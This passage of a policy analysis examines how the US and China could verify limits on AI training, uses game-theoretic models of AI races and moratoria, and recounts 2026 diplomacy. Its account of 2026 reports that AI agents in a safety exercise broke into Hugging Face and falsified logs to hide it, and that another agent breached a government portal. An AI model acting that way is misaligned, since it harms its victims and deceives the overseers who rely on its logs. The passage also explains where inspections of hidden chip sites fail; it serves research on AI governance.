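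Amadori and colleagues are not neutral on this question. One of them, Andrea Miotti, also co-wrote a proposal for an international ban on the largest training runs. Their label "replacement" covers everyone from optimists who expect new jobs to pessimists who expect almost none.

### How rivals could check an AI agreement

Most proposals for an AI treaty would limit training, the computing work that produces a model, because it takes so many chips. They measure training in arithmetic operations, and those that set a specific limit would ban runs above a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

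How easy cheating would be depends largely on the limit. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100. A hidden site with 1,000 such chips could exceed the lower limit in about a month, but it would need about 79 years to exceed the higher one. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed the higher limit in under ten months.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks:

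1. following every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre
2. making sure that monitored chips do only permitted work
3. finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They think the first task is feasible today because so few companies make the essential parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on a similar bottleneck, the small number of rich uranium deposits. The chip bottleneck may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

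Finding undeclared chips is the hardest task. Researchers can trace nearly 16 million of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. One automated search found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government hiding chips could have a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though intelligence agencies may know more than has been published.

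Researchers have proposed many verification methods for the chips that inspectors know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three that use devices and three that rely on people. The table combines the papers' main findings with the information each method might reveal.

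| Method | What it could show | Readiness | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are | Ready for large sites | Little except location |
| A register of chips | Where new chips go | Possible soon | How much computing power each owner has |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are off | Ready | The site's layout and security |
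| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of cheating | Ready, but of uncertain value | Whatever the staff know |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs research | Models, data and code, if the device leaks |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Whether the reported training really took place | Needs research, and a data centre that both sides trust | Models, data and code, if that data centre leaks |
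| Meters and off-switches inside chips | How much work a chip has done | Needs years of research | Less about the work, but an off-switch gives others power over the owner |

The verification methods that would give a rival the most information are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a data centre's traffic for later checking, but the design is only an outline.

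The methods that depend on people could start sooner, and several weak methods can together make detection likely. If three independent sources each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5 per cent. But the sources might not be independent, because a government that vets its staff carefully could defeat both interviews and whistleblowing.

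### What an inspector could carry away

The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is more severe for AI in one respect. An inspector at a missile base may learn how to attack it but cannot take a missile, whereas a spy who copied a finished AI model would have most of what the project had produced. Knowing where the data centres are would also help a rival sabotage them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras without reading any code. They could also group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections within each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange in a big training run.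 But newer training methods require chips to exchange far less data, so the restriction may stop working.

The simplest option is to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require this wherever inspectors could not be sure that chips were doing only permitted work. Inspectors learn almost nothing from an idle chip, so this largely solves the problem of secrecy. But the owner loses whatever the chip would have earned, and governments would accept this only if they thought the danger was very serious.

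Verification looks technically possible for large training runs, and today's methods would be enough for a crude version. The technical studies mostly do not settle how the United States and China would convince each other that the checks were honest, or what either would do about a violation.

### Institutions borrowed from the nuclear age

The best-known proposal is an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023. Haydn Belfield has proposed an International AI Agency together with a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both proposals rely on chips being, like bomb material, scarce physical things that inspectors can count.

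This similarity weakens over time. A bomb will need as much plutonium in 2040 as it does now, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. If the requirement halved every year, a system that needed 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years, and a site that was difficult to hide would become fairly easy to hide. Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its computing limits, and each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

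Rafael Grossi, the director of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he opposed global control of AI. In October the Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely, because it is hard to control how the technology spreads. Off-switches in chips would face even more resistance, because they would go beyond the IAEA's powers. The agency works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

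Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) draws on a different similarity between AI and nuclear technology, which is that both have civilian benefits that countries can bargain with. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", which offered other countries the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology under international supervision. Under O'Keefe's plan, as Hatz summarises it, members would regulate their most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essentials to countries that stayed out. The shared benefits might appeal to a poor country that could never build such systems itself.

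Some researchers see treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention as a model for limiting military AI. In both fields, inspectors struggle to tell forbidden work from permitted work. Where inspection is impractical, these researchers would rely on shared norms and voluntary openness. But the convention has held mainly where governments did not want biological weapons, and the leading powers want military AI.

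China poses the greatest threat to Chips for Peace because it could build its own chips. Both superpowers backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Boudreaux and colleagues, in another study that Hatz reviews, argue that this became possible only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If China stayed outside Chips for Peace, the restrictions would fall on the United States' main rival, and Beijing would probably see the plan much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

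## Does a danger to everyone remove the reason to race?

Superintelligence could kill the people who built it along with everyone else. Governments that believe this might still race to build it, and might need a treaty to prevent that, depending on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a second racer adds to the risk.

### A race with invented numbers

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If only one races, there is a catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, there is a catastrophe with probability p, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0, while a catastrophe gives both −100.

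A state that races alone can expect a payoff of 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. It gets 5 if both hold back, so racing alone is better only if q is below 5/110, or about 4.5 per cent.

If its rival is already racing, a state that holds back can expect −100q, because it loses the race and still suffers any catastrophe. If it joins, it can expect 5(1 − p) − 100p, or 5 − 105p. Joining is better if p is below (5 + 100q)/105, which is about 14.3 per cent when q is 10 per cent.

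| What a state can expect | q = 2%, p = 4% | q = 10%, p = 12% | q = 10%, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 7.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Both race | 0.8 | −7.6 | −16 |
| It holds back alone | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Holding back is always best |

At the lowest risk, each state races whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. In the middle case, a state races only if it expects its rival to race. At the highest risk it holds back even if its rival races. (A fourth case is possible. If q is 2 per cent but p is above 6.7 per cent, each state wants to race only if the other does not, a game that theorists call chicken.)

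A danger to everyone can therefore remove the reason to start a race without removing the reason to join one. A state deciding whether to join compares p with q to see how much its own racing would add to a danger that already exists. In this example, it joins if its racing adds less than about 5 percentage points, or somewhat less when q is high. Even if its rival's project had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, it would join as long as p stayed below about 52 per cent.

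A danger that fell only on racers would deter states from joining a race more than a shared danger does. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of a race for AI supremacy, assumes that developers who ignore safety put only themselves at risk. If the example worked like that, a state that held back would get 0 instead of −10 when q was 10 per cent, and it would join a race only if p were below about 4.8 per cent. When the danger is shared, holding back does not protect a state from its rival's mistakes, so the state has less to lose by racing too.

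### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does no harm if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

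When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If it took any more care, the second team would gain by overtaking it. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and disaster has an 80 per cent chance. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 per cent. Extra teams also tend to make disaster more likely, partly because they narrow the gap between the best team and the next.

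*Racing to the precipice* finds, surprisingly, that information increases the danger. In one case, two teams have maximum enmity, and each team's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. The teams are safer without the information because a team that doesn't know it is in a close race has less reason to reduce safety.

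*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes the result as a race to the bottom, because each firm that cuts its safety encourages its competitors to do the same. But the original model may overstate the appeal of racing. With maximum enmity, a team gets 0 whether its rival wins or a disaster happens, so it has no reason to prefer defeat to disaster. Later models allow a disaster to be much worse than losing.

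### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and change them in three steps. They intend the numbers only to show how a state ranks the outcomes.

| | Supporters' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
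|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change makes the race worse but does not stop it. Each state still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The ranking changes only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of racing alone and raise the value of mutual restraint. They doubt that a small lead would bring dominance, because a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and because a very fast intelligence explosion might leave no government in control.

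In the first step, they add the danger of catastrophe only to the outcome in which both states race. A lone racer could also lose control, a risk the invented example includes as q. Adding this risk to the first step would strengthen their case against starting a race, but it could weaken their case against joining one, since a state that held back would share the danger.

Their final payoffs still favour racing against a rival that races. They decline to say whether a state should race if its rival were certain to do so regardless, because no rival is that certain to race. They also argue that holding back makes a rival less likely to race, whereas racing may convince it that it has to. This is a good answer if the rival has not yet decided, but it is less helpful to a government that has just discovered a rival's secret project.

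In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' assumptions but argue that they count against racing. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved very rapidly and could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. But such a system would be unusually hard to control. Like Aschenbrenner's plan, it would also risk a preventive attack by a rival and dictatorship at home. In their view, a state would have to avoid all three dangers to win.

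This argument holds only if the danger grows faster than the prize. In the invented example, if victory were worth 20 instead of 10, racing alone would be better than mutual restraint until q reached 12.5 per cent. A state would therefore still be tempted to race if a technology doubled the prize and raised q from 3 to 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman show that the prize and the danger come together, but not which is larger, because they do not estimate any of these quantities.

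Rendall and colleagues count war among the dangers of an AI race, along with defeat and loss of control. Adding war could change the result even if each danger looked small. If racing alone brought a 3 per cent chance of losing control and a separate 2 per cent chance of an equally terrible war, the combined risk would be about 4.9 per cent, just enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A government that asked one department about alignment and another about war might conclude from each answer alone that racing was worthwhile.

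In a stag hunt, a state can have good reason to hold back without being sure that its rival will too. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Their argument requires reading the payoff for holding back alone as 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than 11 per cent. In the middle column of the invented example, the figure is about 29 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

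### When a moratorium would hold

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be before states would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race or pause. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. Four quantities determine the outcome:

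- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing
- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of a safe win
- the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

They find four possible situations. In the first, both states race, and in the second, both pause. In the third, either outcome can be stable, depending on whether the states trust each other. In the fourth, which they call subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

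The table applies the formulas in the paper's appendix to two equally capable states. A cost of 2 means losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

| Two equal states | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

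The states are in a stag hunt between the two figures. More uncertainty about the technology makes a pause easier, because the advantage of racing is less clear. Sharing the prize, which governments could arrange by treaty, also makes a pause easier. This effect gives some support to plans that promise the losers access to the benefits of AI.

A lead meant for safety can encourage the other state to race. Suppose the harm from losing control is 2, the winner takes all and uncertainty is low. Two equal states could keep a moratorium if they trusted each other. But if one state has a lead slightly larger than the speed it could gain by racing, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader has room to be careful, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but the follower's best chance is to race while the leader is being careful. The follower would pause too only if the harm rose above about 3.6.

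In this model, even if both states "pause", they are still competing, slowly and carefully, because one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. A permanent ban would take the prize away from both, which might suit a laggard better than a frontrunner. The model also assumes that the states choose only once and that the race ends with the first superintelligence.

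Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes created since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown. But the model depends on how governments weigh that danger against defeat, and polls about AI risk do not measure this.

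### When governments disagree about the risk

All these calculations assume that both states believe the same numbers. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe run from zero to above 95 per cent. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, according to Roussel and colleagues, which is close to the threshold at which the game changes. That is a coincidence, since the payoffs are invented, but it shows that two well-informed governments could easily be on opposite sides of such a threshold.

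Suppose one government believes the risks in the first column of the invented example, 2 per cent if one side races and 4 per cent if both do. The other believes those in the second column, 10 and 12 per cent. The first government is more optimistic, and it starts the race whatever its rival does. The second would have kept an agreement, but once the first is racing it expects −10 if it holds back and −7.6 if it joins, so it joins. If it thought that a race by both carried a 20 per cent risk, it would stay out and the first would race alone.

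More players make it more likely that at least one is too optimistic. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose the true value of q is 8 per cent, and each government independently has a 20 per cent chance of underestimating it so badly that racing looks worthwhile. The chance that at least one government makes this mistake is 36 per cent with two governments and 67 per cent with five.

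Governments may also agree that AI is dangerous but think the danger comes mainly from the other country's laboratories. Suppose each believes that its own project would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 15 per cent chance. If both are equally likely to win a race, each would put the chance of catastrophe at 8.5 per cent. For each government, racing alone is then worth 7.8, mutual restraint 5, a race by both about −3.9, and leaving the race to the rival −15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the fear of catastrophe makes it worse because each government thinks it is protecting the world by trying to win.

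Shared research on the risks could correct some of these mistakes. A government that is ahead has reason to distrust a warning from a rival that is behind, since the rival would benefit if it slowed down. Evidence from the government's own laboratories would be harder to dismiss.

### When defeat is as bad as extinction

The example gives defeat a value of 0, a hundred points better than catastrophe. Many officials would reject that gap, because a government that puts the state's survival first may consider defeat as bad as catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman point out that such a government would accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent chance that its rival would build superintelligence instead.

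If defeat also counts as −100 in the invented example, a lone racer is unaffected because it cannot be defeated, so the temptation to race alone still disappears once q is above 4.5 per cent. But a state that holds back while its rival races is now certain to get −100, through either defeat or catastrophe. Racing gives it some chance of winning, so it joins the race whenever p is below 100 per cent.

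The game is still a stag hunt when q is 10 per cent and p is 12 per cent, but a state now needs to be about 89 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, compared with 29 per cent before. This seriously weakens the claim that verification can be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman adopt the realist assumption that a state treats being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, but in their payoffs a state loses only one point by holding back alone instead of joining the race. If they applied the assumption consistently, their argument would still show that mutual restraint is best, but states would need much stronger evidence that their rivals would hold back.

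Reassuring states about what happens to the loser might therefore help most. If a treaty or a surviving nuclear deterrent cut the harm of losing from 100 to 20, the required confidence would fall to about 65 per cent.

### Presidents and companies

A state's leaders can have interests that differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties also compete for the presidency every four years, and that moves that help them win may be bad for the country. Suppose a president ignores any catastrophe that would happen after leaving office, and so counts the loss from catastrophe as 40 instead of 100. Racing alone then beats restraint until q reaches 10 per cent. A leader who wanted the domestic power that superintelligence could bring might also value victory more than citizens would.

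Companies have an even weaker incentive to stop, because they can lose only what they own. In the invented example, if a catastrophe were no worse for a company than losing to its competitor, it would race alone until q reached 50 per cent. The thresholds are similarly high in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which uses a game in which a disaster wipes out the unsafe player's winnings. If players must stick to one approach, both being unsafe is the only stable outcome when the risk is below about 51.5 per cent, and both being safe is the only one above about 92 per cent. Either outcome is possible in between.

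In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

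Suppose two companies' profits each grow by 20 per cent a year when both race, and safety research advances at half the top speed of development. If both slowed development to the pace of safety research, their profits would grow by 10 per cent a year with no risk. Both would prefer this once racing carried a yearly risk of catastrophe above roughly 10 per cent, but each would still need to expect the other to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when risk is low. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely but does not rule out a race.

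They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Several of these models produce the same three ranges of risk, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because all of them weigh a prize for winning against a loss that grows with the danger. None of them can establish which range the world is in. The company models do show that a government that left the decision to its AI companies would get more racing than it wanted, because it would bear losses that the companies ignore.

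### Seeing whether the rival has stopped

In the prisoner's dilemma of the first column, a state that has promised to hold back can gain by racing in secret. It expects 7.8 if nobody notices, 0.8 if its rival finds out in time to join the race, and 5 if it keeps its promise. To remove the incentive to cheat, inspectors would need at least a 40 per cent chance of exposing the project in time. In the stag hunt of the second column, neither state wants to cheat, so inspection is needed only to assure each that the other is holding back.

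Timing matters as much as the chance of detection. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to companies that hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its competitor reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

This seems to contradict the result that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in whether competitors can respond to each other. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing the gap between them only tells them how much safety they must give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can speed up when they see a competitor pulling ahead, which gives each company a reason not to try it. Knowing whether a rival is keeping its promise therefore supports restraint, but knowing how close the race is may encourage competitors to take more risk. Real inspections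 could easily reveal both.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about keeping the two apart. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not yet integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, and that states could protect their secrets by training such systems in different data centres from those that run military AI. The first condition is doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell. Inspectors would then have to decide which of a company's ordinary upgrades broke the agreement, which would require knowing how capable its newest model was.

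## Do warnings and accidents make governments cooperate on AI?

Diplomacy gives some evidence of how much governments fear a catastrophe compared with losing a race, which models of the race cannot show. American and Chinese officials began discussing the dangers of AI in 2023. In 2026 they had new reasons to worry, including a cyberattack that AI agents carried out without permission. By December the two governments had agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep talking, but neither had agreed to slow down.

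### The first talks

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the declaration set no limits on anyone.

Two weeks later President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The talks that followed in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The delegation soon turned to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit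 a capability as a trap.

They had some reason to, because an agreement that keeps countries in their current positions on AI hurts those that are behind the most, and the United States was already using chip export controls to stay ahead.

Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this "a breaking of the seal". But neither country had to give anything up, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and the agreement included no way for either to check that the other was complying.

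### A race with one winner

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found that it was not particularly interested. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

According to the Russian news agency TASS, Trump said in December 2025 that AI could have only one winner, probably the United States or China. At the same event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get around it, so he was already treating AI as something that might decide a contest over nuclear weapons.

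### What changed in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company held it back from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed within a few weeks.

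Mythos also made Chinese researchers worry about being left behind. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Swiss talks, said that many of them were impressed "to the point of despair", and that some Chinese laboratory leaders thought they might never catch up. Mythos therefore gave Beijing a reason to speed up its AI development as well as to talk about safety.

The May summit seems to have produced little on AI. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists new boards for trade and investment, aircraft orders and farm purchases among the results, but no agreement on AI.

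In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Unlike these incidents, Mythos showed what a hostile person or government might do with a powerful model, which is a familiar kind of danger. At Hugging Face, no government had chosen to attack anyone. If agents like the ones in these incidents got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might reasonably think that Washington had sent them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

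### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the proposal did not cover chip export controls, the subject that had derailed the talks in 2024. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. (It was the first under Trump. The Biden administration had held the earlier one.)

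Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington a few days later. According to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the agreement set up a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was to take place by November. The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, though the two governments' accounts of later meetings differ much more.

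The US and China did not fully agree on what to call AI. Trump said Xi liked his term "super intelligence", or SI, which the US government now uses for AI in general. The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint.

Two days before the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". After the summit, he made clear that he had not agreed to slow down, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He said the United States led China by a year or more and gave this as his reason for sharing little: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

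Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would have a lead of that size so that it could use some of it to work on safety, but Trump did not offer to do so.

### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use their next meeting to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange of testing methods was the most promising part of the plan, since it could make both countries' models safer rather than just help officials after something had gone wrong.

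Within a week, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule could hurt China considerably. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China objected to the rule but held off retaliating.

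Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act alone in "major military actions". The two governments put no such agreement in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account says the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentions no limits on military systems.

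If both leaders did agree to this, it goes further than the 2024 accord, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has said what counts as a major action, or whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. A human's approval offers little protection if an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of a hundred targets, and foreign inspectors could hardly tell whether anyone had read the list. Both armed forces also want to move faster. The Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's army hopes to use AI to act before its enemies can.

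Trump separately announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. At the same press conference, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

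The table shows how matters stood in early December.

| Subject | What the two sides have said | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments announced it in September | A definition of an incident, and confirmation that the channel works |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments announced it in September | Confirmation of the exchange due in November |
| Sharing of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Confirmation that it has begun |
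| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed; China's account is much vaguer | A written text, definitions and any means of checking |
| Joint guardrails | Trump announced them | Any content or timetable |
| Slower development | Trump has refused, and senior Chinese advisers have argued against it | Acceptance by either government |

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who had set up the dialogue, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of the dialogue and the channel is unclear, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

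### Whether the channel would help

The incident channel resembles the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, but making it work is harder because a government may have no idea what a private company's AI agents are doing. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew what orders their own forces had, even if they could not always control them.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to establish quickly who is responsible for an AI incident. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the US government would have had no useful explanation to give China for a week.

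Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

Governments would also have to believe each other's accident reports. Suppose one country suffers 30 cyber intrusions from another in a year, of which 10 are accidents by AI agents and 20 are deliberate. If the responsible government reports every accident but also passes off half of its deliberate attacks as accidents, only half of its reports are true. A warning is more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because the sender gives up the chance to go undetected. This is a good reason to have strict domestic reporting rules, which would let governments send warnings early.

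### What China says it wants

Chinese officials present AI safety as a task for China and the United States together, and also for the United Nations. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xinhua also reported that a month earlier a foreign ministry spokesman had stressed the UN's central role and said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States.

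Beijing objects to almost everything the United States does to stay ahead. After the chip rule, a Chinese scholar urged Washington to address the "negative factors" it had introduced (quoted in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

Calls for shared rules suit a country that is behind, so American officials have reason to be wary of them. Remler thinks Beijing is not behind by choice, although it says it prefers practical uses of AI to a race for AGI. Beijing's calls may still be sincere, because a country that expects to lose a race has good reason to want the winner to be careful.

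China has not offered to slow down either. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected recent calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. "Development is paramount," he said. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests.

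The same discussion suggests how far Chinese thinking has moved since 2024. Gao wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong called for compulsory incident reporting and wanted the two countries to agree on what an AI accident is. The panel spent much of its time on AI systems that build their own successors, and its members agreed that the industry was already dealing with this. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. These men treated loss of control as a practical concern, though they advise the government and do not speak for it.

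### Countries without leading AI companies

Most countries have no company that could build the most advanced AI, but they share the danger. Australia, for example, took no part in the September agreement, although an OpenAI agent had entered one of its government's systems.

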